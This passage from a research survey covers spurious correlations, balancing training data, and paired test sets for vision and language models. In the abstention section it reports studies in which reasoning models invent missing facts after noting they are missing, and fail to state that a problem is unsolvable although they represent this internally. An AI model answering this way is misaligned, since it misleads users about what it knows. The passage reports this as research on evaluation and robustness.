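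Another proposal was to stop fine-tuning on large task datasets once models score close to humans, and instead give a pretrained model only instructions or a few dozen examples. A model that never trains on SNLI cannot learn from it that "nobody" predicts contradiction. Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that models could still pick up other spurious correlations from pretraining.

Practice has since moved a long way in this direction, and most people now use general models by prompting them. But developers still fine-tune these models at large scale on instructions, human preferences and rewards for correct answers, and those data contain correlations too.

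In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the link between a question's grammatical pattern and its subject. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern and 40% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. Replacing key words with their antonyms in the usual pattern only lowered accuracy to 93%.

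Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the same problem in models they had not trained. OLMo-2-7B's score on classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the reworded instructions used a pattern from another domain. Llama-4-Maverick's score in the matching test on inference fell only from 84% to 81%. They recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which is a form of richer context.

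Prompts can also contain shortcuts that do not come from the training data, such as a user's remark that "I believe the answer is B". The remark is non-causal because it does not change which answer is correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested two small models on questions the models would otherwise get wrong. Both followed such hints more than half the time, whether or not the hint was right.

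Gupta and colleagues then compared four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. All four worked to some extent, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is close to what Schwartz and Stanovsky feared from balancing, because the models learned to discount a cue without learning when to trust it. Two of the methods also removed less than a tenth of the hint's harmful effect when it came at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning.

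Whether following a correct hint is a fault again depends on the definition. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes only when the hint is present, so using a correct hint would count as a shortcut. That definition suits a test of reasoning. Gupta and colleagues want models to keep using correct hints, which suits an assistant whose user may know something relevant.

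Reinforcement learning can create new shortcuts without noticeably lowering accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which called for running code. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that resembled a label from a web index. On grade-school mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web 40.1% of the time when the tag was present and 0.9% when it was absent. Its accuracy was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test that scored only answers would have missed the habit.

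Code-related tags on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect, apparently because the agent never got much better at those problems. Yang and colleagues removed the search habit without rebalancing the data. They had another model judge each tool call and penalised the unnecessary ones, which reduced searches on the tagged problems to 0.2%.

Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious correlations, and even the best models often relied on these correlations. Fine-tuning on artificial counterexamples helped with correlations that were not in the training data, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

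### Letting models abstain or ask

The remaining proposal was to let models decline to answer or ask for more information. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model which must always choose a label has "nothing to lose" by using a weak cue. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't make clear whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and methods for tracing its decision pointed to "great" or "surprise".

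*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same argument about chatbots. If a benchmark gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, guessing raises the score. The paper recommends changing how existing benchmarks score admissions of uncertainty, since adding a few special tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Many benchmark questions call for a guess. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimate that between 16% and just over half of the questions in four common datasets lack information needed to settle the answer. Their title question, for example, does not specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. When a language model filled in the missing details, GPT-4o's score on one dataset rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model was given the expected answers, so this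 gain is an upper limit. The classifier that flagged the questions was right only about three quarters of the time.

Greater ability did not by itself make models more likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that could not be answered as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on weight and the weight is not given. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it, and sometimes invented the missing facts after stating that they were missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution, but still fail to state this in their answers. A carefully written system prompt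 made models in *AbstentionBench* decline more often.

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 also usually answered when a question lacked essential information. The researchers took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

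A default is less risky when the answer makes it explicit, because the user can then correct it. Only 27 of the 471 answers to the incomplete questions first mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The instructions to answer accurately and concisely may have made such statements less common.

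## When balancing a known attribute works

Few people would object if a bird classifier ignored the background of a photograph. When every example is labelled for an unwanted attribute like this, a designer can balance the attribute without counting words or guessing at combinations. In the early 2020s, this approach did about as well as much more elaborate methods.

### Equal groups against more complex methods

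Idrissi and colleagues compared seven ways of training on Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CelebA. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the attribute is whether the person is labeled male or female. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The most successful alternative to balancing was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss. Another alternative, Just Train Twice, needs no attribute labels for training. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong many times over. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

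| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Cutting classes to equal size | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Sampling classes equally often | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
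| Sampling groups equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, cutting groups to equal size did slightly better on average, although it kept only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the CelebA images. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its correlation is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, so removing the correlation helps less than discarding 96% of the data hurts.

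For all seven methods, the researchers chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Attribute labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balanced much less data. They trained a whole network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way. They then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer, using a small set of fresh examples with groups of equal size. This second step is logistic regression on the features the network has learned. The table again shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

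| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by four to five points on the other datasets. The gain on CelebA looks very large partly because the baseline was so low. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with ordinary training, probably because they had tuned it for that metric.

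The method works because networks often learn the relevant features even when they mostly rely on spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

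Using examples that the network was not trained on also matters, because no weights can balance the features of a network that already fits all its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a last layer trained on held-out data did much better than one trained on the data already used to train the rest of the network.

Hill and colleagues checked whether the two-stage procedure itself makes models more robust. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the second set was better balanced than the first, so most of the benefit comes from the balance. MultiNLI was again an exception, since worst-group accuracy dropped as the groups approached equal size.

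Retraining the last layer can't always undo what the earlier layers have learned. Image networks tend to classify by texture, while people go by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, and the share of its decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the altered images gives 81.4%.

### Sufficient conditions for success

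Joint balancing turns the original distribution P of inputs X, labels Y and attributes Z into

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z)P(Y)P(Z).

It therefore changes how common each combination of label and attribute is, but not what the inputs in that combination look like.

Schrouff and colleagues asked when the best model for Q is also robust, meaning that its expected loss stays the same however the label and attribute correlate when it is used. They divided the input into three parts, C, B and M. In animal photographs, the core part C is the animal, which has no causal link to the attribute. B is the background, which has no causal link to the label. M is anything that depends on both the label and the attribute, such as fur whose colour varies with the habitat.

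Balancing yields a robust model if two conditions hold in the balanced data:

- Q(C | Y, Z) = Q(C | Y). Among examples with the same label, the core part does not vary with the attribute.
- E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | C]. Once the core part is known, the rest of the input does not improve the prediction of the label.

If the rest of the input adds nothing, the best model for Q uses only C. C is independent of Z given the label Y, so changing the correlation between Y and Z does not change the joint distribution of C and Y, or this model's loss. Q is one of the possible settings, and no other model has a lower loss on it, so no other model has a lower worst-case loss.

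Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions on the original data for a designer who can observe all three parts. C must be independent of Z given Y, and B and M together must be independent of Y and C given Z. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work even when they don't hold. They apply to the best possible model, which training may not find.

### Four causal structures

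Schrouff and colleagues tested four causal structures by adding artificial attributes to existing data. They measured accuracy on data like the training set and on data without the correlation. The table gives the results in percent, with worst-group accuracy measured on the uncorrelated data.

| Training data | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, no correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
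| Digits with coloured band, unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits with coloured band, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Reviews, equal classes only | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits with a second attribute, balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits with a mixed attribute, balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

In the simplest case, the model had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image correlated with the answer. The digit determines the core pixels and the attribute determines the band, so both conditions hold. Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and the band's colour could no longer be decoded from the model's internal representation.

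The reviews came from Amazon, and the model had to predict whether readers had rated them helpful. The text influences the rating, so causation runs from the input to the label. The artificial attribute was a string of letters attached to common words, turning "the" into either "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". Balancing made the model robust, but Schrouff and colleagues point out that its accuracy was well below the 65.8% of the model trained on equal classes. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the other model could use the artificial attribute to reach 65.8%. When the correlation was absent, the balanced model was more accurate.

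In the next experiment, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross in one of the top corners of the digit images. The cross correlated with both the digit and the coloured band, but they balanced only the band. The model could still use the cross, much as the image models in the leakage study could still use unlabelled objects after the researchers balanced gender.

In the last experiment, the band had one colour when both Y and Z were 0 and the other colour in every other case. Balancing makes Y independent of Z but not of the colour. If Y and Z are each 0 half the time, Y is always 0 when the band has the rarer colour, and Y is 1 two times out of three when it has the other colour. A model that uses only the colour is then right 75% of the time on perfectly balanced data. It fails when the colour starts to depend on Z alone, because images with Y = 1 can then have the colour that appeared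 only with Y = 0 in training.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting a causal arrow

Balancing the digits with a coloured band gives the data we would have seen without the unwanted influence, but balancing the reviews does not. Suppose each of 200 reviews is either clear or unclear and carries either the mark "xxxx" or "yyyy". Clarity, the core feature, is independent of the mark, and both are correlated with helpful ratings.

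| Mark | Clear, helpful | Clear, unhelpful | Unclear, helpful | Unclear, unhelpful | Clear before balancing | Clear after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xxxx | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 40% |
| yyyy | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 60% |

Of the 100 reviews with the first mark, 70 are helpful, so balancing gives each helpful review a weight of 50/70 and each unhelpful one a weight of 50/30. The clear reviews with this mark then have a total weight of 45 × 50/70 + 5 × 50/30, or about 40. The clear reviews with the second mark have a total weight of about 60. Balancing has removed the link between mark and rating but created one between mark and clarity. If the mark had never influenced the rating, clarity would have stayed independent of the mark.

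The new link can interfere with a later correction. One common regularizer penalises a model when its predictions are distributed differently for different values of the attribute. On the original reviews, the model can use clarity without penalty because clarity is equally common with both marks. On the balanced reviews, using clarity would make the predictions differ between marks, so the penalty discourages it. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with real reviews, the penalty made models trained on the original data robust. For models trained on balanced data, a medium penalty reduced robustness, and accuracy was lower across the test sets.

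For images, where the label comes first, a suitable penalty compares predictions only among examples with the same label. Adding this penalty when training on balanced data made little difference for the digits with a plain coloured band but helped considerably for those with the mixed colour. With a hidden second attribute, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, presumably because the model then relied on the green cross alone.

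Schrouff and colleagues used these patterns to diagnose CelebA, whose causal structure is unknown. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining the network on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%. Training on the original data with a penalty almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%, so the model performed about equally badly for both. These results resemble those for the digits with a hidden second attribute. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes are involved, although they found no major one among the annotations.

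### Independent overall but not given the input

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already described the problem with mixed features. Balancing makes the label Y and the attribute Z independent, but a model predicts Y from the input X, and Y and Z can still depend on each other once X is known.

Their example has a numerical label y, an unwanted attribute z and two inputs:

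x₁ = y − z + noise, x₂ = y + z + noise.

Suppose x₁ is y − z plus noise and x₂ is y + z plus noise, where y has variance 1, z has variance 0.5, and the noise has variance 1.5 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂. In balanced data, z alone does not help predict y, but it does once x₂ is known. If x₂ is 3, for example, learning that z is 2 lowers the best guess for y. The best prediction from balanced data is 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂, which gives more weight to the less noisy input. This equals 0.70y + 0.17z plus noise, so the prediction still depends on z. In a setting where z tends to equal −4y, the two terms cancel and leave only noise, which is worse than always guessing the average. The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this problem because z drops out of it.

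After balancing, Puli and colleagues therefore train a representation of the input to carry as much information about the label as possible, with a penalty if the attribute still helps predict the label once the representation is known. They prove that when the attribute gives no such help, predictions from the representation are never worse than predictions made without the input, however the label and attribute correlate.

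The extra step is unnecessary if the input reveals the attribute exactly, because the attribute then adds no information beyond the input. A clearly visible attribute is therefore safer to balance than a faint one.

### Combining X-rays from two hospitals

Hospitals leave clear traces in their images. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that a network could tell two public collections of chest X-rays from two others using a square of only 8 × 8 pixels. Disease rates also differ between the collections, so recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another.

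One study trained models for nine diagnostic labels, using images from either one hospital or two, and tested every model on images from both hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, even though it made the training data more like the test data. To balance a pair of hospitals, the study removed images, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched.

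In 45 of those 47 cases, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination, but only 33 of the balanced combinations beat the single hospital. In the other 61 cases, where adding the second hospital's data had not done harm, balancing made results worse 26 times. Compton and colleagues attribute this to the data lost in balancing. When they held the size of the training set constant, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all cases, compared with about a quarter without that control.

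Removing healthy patients also raises the overall share of disease in the training data, which makes a model more likely to predict disease. Some of the improvement may come from this rather than from balancing the hospitals. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%, so the models were probably missing most of the sick patients in the worst group. A higher share of disease would help with that even if the hospitals were not balanced.

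Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Models for this label also represented the hospital least clearly, with 93% accuracy in identifying it compared with 99% for other labels. This fits the argument about faint attributes, but the evidence comes from only one label.

### Removing examples or repeating them

Removing common examples can give very different results from repeating or upweighting rare ones, even when the target proportions are the same. When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping and with very little regularization, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points if they sampled each group with equal probability, but by only 1.5 points if they cut the groups to equal size.

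LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes instead of groups and trained networks until they fit the data almost perfectly. When they did this by repeating or upweighting examples, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, reports the same collapse on both datasets when groups are balanced, and also on MultiNLI when groups are upweighted.

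LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the smallest group. If all four CelebA groups are sampled equally often, one pass through the data shows each blond man about 29 times on average and each non-blond woman 0.57 times, so the network can memorise the blond men. The fading of weights in large networks would lead to a similar result. Early stopping seems to help with both problems.

Idrissi and colleagues argue that early stopping helps because a briefly trained model has not yet seen all the majority examples, which resembles removing the unseen ones. They estimate that their CelebA model saw 44% of the majority examples in three passes. Their own formula, however, gives roughly that share after one pass and about 82% for the largest group after three, so early stopping resembles removing examples less than they suggest.

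When a designer can balance only the classes, removing examples can lower worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small group of 184 birds on the unusual background. Cutting that class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of them, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, all the blond men are in the smaller class, so cutting the larger class raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improved.

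They also tried a compromise, which removes part of the larger class and then samples both classes equally often. It did better than removing, repeating or upweighting on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse, but plain removal still worked best.

### Balancing a billion images and captions

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried balancing at the scale of pretraining. They trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions, each on a billion image–caption pairs. They distinguish representation bias, where a model favours "man" over "woman" for pictures with no evidence of either, from association bias, where it links an occupation with one gender.

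Their algorithm, called M4 for Multi-Modal Moment Matching, gives each pair a weight q, which serves as its probability of staying in the data. For each sensitive attribute s with target share π and each label y, the weights should satisfy

E[q(s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q(s − π)y] ≈ 0.

When the attribute is gender and the labels are occupations, the equation on the left sets the shares of men and women in the whole dataset to their targets. The two equations together set the same shares within each occupation, such as among pilots. When the equations have no exact solution, M4 penalises violations. About 90% of the pairs remained after sampling.

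A model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also balanced gender against a list of proxies suggested by a language model, such as "computer" and "briefcase". Compared with balancing occupations alone, adding the proxies reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the extra requirements competed with the original ones.

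Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model was trained on, even if that was just the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether it came early or late. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for one gender but does less to reduce stereotypes.

Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at retrieving the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people, who rarely appear in the classification tests but often do in the retrieval tests.

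The drop in performance disappeared in a later run with SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, on ten billion examples with the poorly matching pairs filtered out. Balancing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of images for which the right caption was among the top five from 86.0% to 87.1%. Because the model, the filtering and the length of training changed together, the comparison does not show which of them helped. The strongest link between an occupation and a gender remained large. On one set of face photographs, balancing reduced the gap between the model's chances of picking the man and the woman from 38.8 to 29.9 points.

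### Selecting examples without attribute labels

Labelling an attribute can be expensive, or objectionable when the attribute is something like religion. Several methods therefore try to infer which examples go against a correlation from how a trained network performs on them. Just Train Twice uses the errors a network makes early in training. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with weights proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts about 24 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Hill and colleagues analysed this method and concluded that it works because the weights indirectly balance the groups.

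Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training has finished, when the network classifies both typical examples and exceptions correctly. Kumar assumes that the network handles typical examples with a shared rule but has memorised the exceptions one by one, so a small change to the input should change its answer much more often for an exception. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

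The gain is hard to compare with those in other papers, because ordinary training on Waterbirds scored 57.3% here, 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues. Mislabelled or unusually difficult examples may also be fragile, in which case a method of this kind would give them extra weight.

Other recent methods make different assumptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) aims to select a subset in which all groups are equally common, and its analysis assumes that each class has a majority that follows the correlation and a minority that goes against it. UrbanCars would not fit that assumption because it has two shortcuts. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) relies on how samples cluster, which can help only if the clusters are related to the unwanted attribute.

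"Without attribute labels" often refers only to the training data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) counts Just Train Twice among the methods that need group labels for validation, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists label use in training and in validation separately. Just Train Twice lost almost 20 points of worst-group accuracy when Idrissi and colleagues removed the validation labels. Kumar's method uses no group labels at any stage.

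Inferred labels can also replace the true ones in methods designed for known groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters explanations of a network's decisions. Accuracy was generally lower than with the true labels, although group DRO did better with the inferred ones on a version of CelebA about smiling. The comparison excludes datasets for which SpRAy's labels were too poor to use, so it probably overstates how well inferred labels would work for someone who cannot check them.

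## Balancing and pruning test sets

A test set is easier to design than training data because models do not learn from it. Its designers can choose a class of shortcuts, such as all rules that ignore the image, and arrange the questions so that no model using such a rule scores well. A high score then rules out that class, even if other shortcuts still work.

### Two images for every question

Suppose a test asks each question about two images, and the correct answers differ. A deterministic model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it never gets both right, and its accuracy on the whole test is at most 50%.

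A model that guesses at random can get both items right in some pairs. If it answers A with probability p and A′ with probability p′, then p + p′ is at most 1, so its expected accuracy is still at most half. If it guesses independently on each item, it gets both right with probability p × p′, which is at most ¼, reached only when p = p′ = ½. A uniform guesser with four options gets 25% of items and 6.25% of pairs right on average. On 1,000 pairs, the best guesser's pair score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a score of 30% is very unlikely to come from guessing.

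The limit holds however the model arrives at its answers, whether it has learned that questions beginning "Do you see a" usually have the answer "yes", learned that bananas are yellow, or memorised the question with one of its answers. Pairing balances every combination of words in the question, including the whole question. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that this kind of balance leaves nothing to learn in a dataset of texts. Here, though, the image still determines the answer.

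Even after pairing, a model can still use shortcuts that depend on the image. If the added images came from a different website and mostly had the answer "no", a model could score well by recognising which website an image came from. A model might also answer "yes" to any question about a surfboard when the image shows the sea. Pairing exposes that shortcut only if the other image shows the sea without a surfboard, which is one reason to choose similar images.

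VQA v2, introduced in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), was an early large dataset of this kind. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already matched yes/no questions with pairs of clip-art scenes, because people could edit a scene until the answer changed. Photographs were much harder to edit, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues showed crowd workers 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but the original answer was wrong.

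Goyal and colleagues explain that equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would not have been enough, because the opening words of a question also predicted its answer. In the original dataset, questions starting with "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

In practice the guarantee was only partial. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% of the new pairs, the most common answer was the same for both images. Out of 100 original questions, 22 therefore have one image and 78 have two, which makes 178 items. A perfect guesser without images could get one item right for every question and a second for about seven of them, so it could score at most 107 out of 178, or about 60% instead of 50%.

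Goyal and colleagues' text-only model scored far below that ceiling. Its accuracy was 48.2% when trained and tested on the original data, and 43.0% when trained and tested on the balanced data. The best model with images fell only from 60.4% to 59.1%, so its lead grew from 12 to 16 points. The balanced training set was about twice as large, which helped both models.

### Two images and two questions

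*NaturalBench* (2024) also pairs the questions. Each group has two images and two questions. If the answer to the first question is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, the answers to the second question are reversed. The label is then the XOR of image and question, so neither predicts it alone.

To build the groups, the researchers looked for pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP or a similar image–text model had matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT wrote questions that distinguish the two captions, and human annotators discarded questions with wrong or unclear answers. The table compares the scores of some models and people with the best scores that simple strategies can achieve. *NaturalBench* reports the scores for guessing, models and people, and the other rows follow from the benchmark's design.

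| | Single items | Both images for a question | Both questions for an image | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image, at best | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the question, at best | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Adds up separate clues, at best | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
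| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

The third row describes a model that gives the image one number and the question another, and answers "yes" if their sum is positive. For example, it might have learned which pictures and questions tend to go with "yes". Such a model can get three of the four items right but never all four. Each image and each question occurs once with "yes" and once with "no", so the two "yes" items have the same total as the two "no" items. To get all four right, the first total would have to be positive and the second not. Three out of four is the same 75% that a majority vote reaches on a parity label. Accuracy on single items therefore overstates such a model's ability, and only the score for complete groups excludes this class of shortcut.

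Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, work out exactly which comparisons have this property. They take two images u₁ and u₂ with matching captions v₁ and v₂, and ask whether a model's matching score s is higher for the correct pairs than for the swapped ones:

Δ = s(u₁, v₁) + s(u₂, v₂) − s(u₁, v₂) − s(u₂, v₁).

If s is the sum of one number that depends only on the image and another that depends only on the caption, the terms cancel and Δ = 0, which counts as half right. They prove that a weighted comparison cancels all such scores if and only if each image and each caption has the same total weight on both sides. It is therefore not enough for the images and captions on the two sides to be roughly similar.

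The theorem does not cover shortcuts that use the image and caption together, such as checking whether the photograph contains the objects that the caption mentions. To exclude this shortcut, Zhou and Xiang also built stricter comparisons from COCO photographs, in which both objects appear in the image and only the stated relation is false. On these comparisons, CLIP's matching score was close to chance for left and right, but 76.3% for which object was larger. CLIP's apparent skill at matching pictures with captions thus came largely from detecting which objects were present.

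Pairing prevents undeserved credit, but it can also hide ability, because a model biased towards answering "yes" can fail many pairs even when it can detect the difference between the images. The scores in the table imply that o3 gave the same answer for both images about a quarter of the time. When *NaturalBench* compared the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers to force a different answer for each image, GPT-4o got both right for 94.0% of questions, up from 65.0%. Forcing different answers raises the success rate of guessing from a quarter to a half, but most of the gain must come from information that the model had extracted from the images and not used.

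### Training a text-only model on the test set

Most benchmarks have no pairs, so researchers check them by running a model without the images. Brown and colleagues object that this measures only what the model can already answer without them. A model trained on similar data may learn patterns that no current model has picked up.

They show this with VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms. They used the benchmark's question templates to generate 10,000 training questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the score with the video would have concluded that the model's spatial understanding had improved greatly.

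Their remedy, the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a partial-input probe on the test set itself. It splits the questions into five parts, fine-tunes the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and scores it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one processor.

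The difference between the probe's score and the same model's zero-shot score (its score before fine-tuning) measures how much the probe learned from the test set. The table gives the results from the October 2026 revision of the paper, with GPT-4o's accuracy without images for comparison.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other parts | Change | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
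| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

A model can learn regularities from the questions and answers in VSI-Bench. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and a dishwasher is nearly always about 90 centimetres long. The probe learned almost nothing from MMMU, which consists of college-level questions with images, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that it mostly used knowledge from pretraining. This fits their finding that scores without images rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

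The two problems need different fixes. If half of the counting answers are "2", the designer can collect rooms with other numbers of chairs. That would not help with an art history question that gives enough detail to identify the painter. Pairing addresses both problems because the limit it puts on guessing does not depend on how a model guesses.

The separation is less clear than it appears in the table. Training may also teach the probe how to format its answers, or to use knowledge it already had, such as the size of a dishwasher. On CV-Bench, many zero-shot answers named no option, and Brown and colleagues gave them credit for a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the change from 13.1 to 18.4 points. On MMMU, the change is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when measured by the share of questions answered correctly. Some of GPT-4o's 52.3%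 could also come from questions it had seen in pretraining, and remembering them is a form of prior knowledge that doesn't require knowing about art or medicine.

A probe may also learn about a room from one question and use that information to answer another question about the same room. Keeping all questions about a room in the same part of the data lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

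For a paired test set, how the data is split matters much more. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with an imaginary brain-scan experiment. It has four sessions, each with one measurement of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two sessions and B in the other two. The first measurement in a session is always 10 and the second is always 20, so the design is balanced and the conditions have the same average. But if a researcher holds out a session in which A came first, B came first in two of the three sessions left for training. The classifier learns that low values mean B and gets both held-out measurements wrong. The same happens whichever session is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

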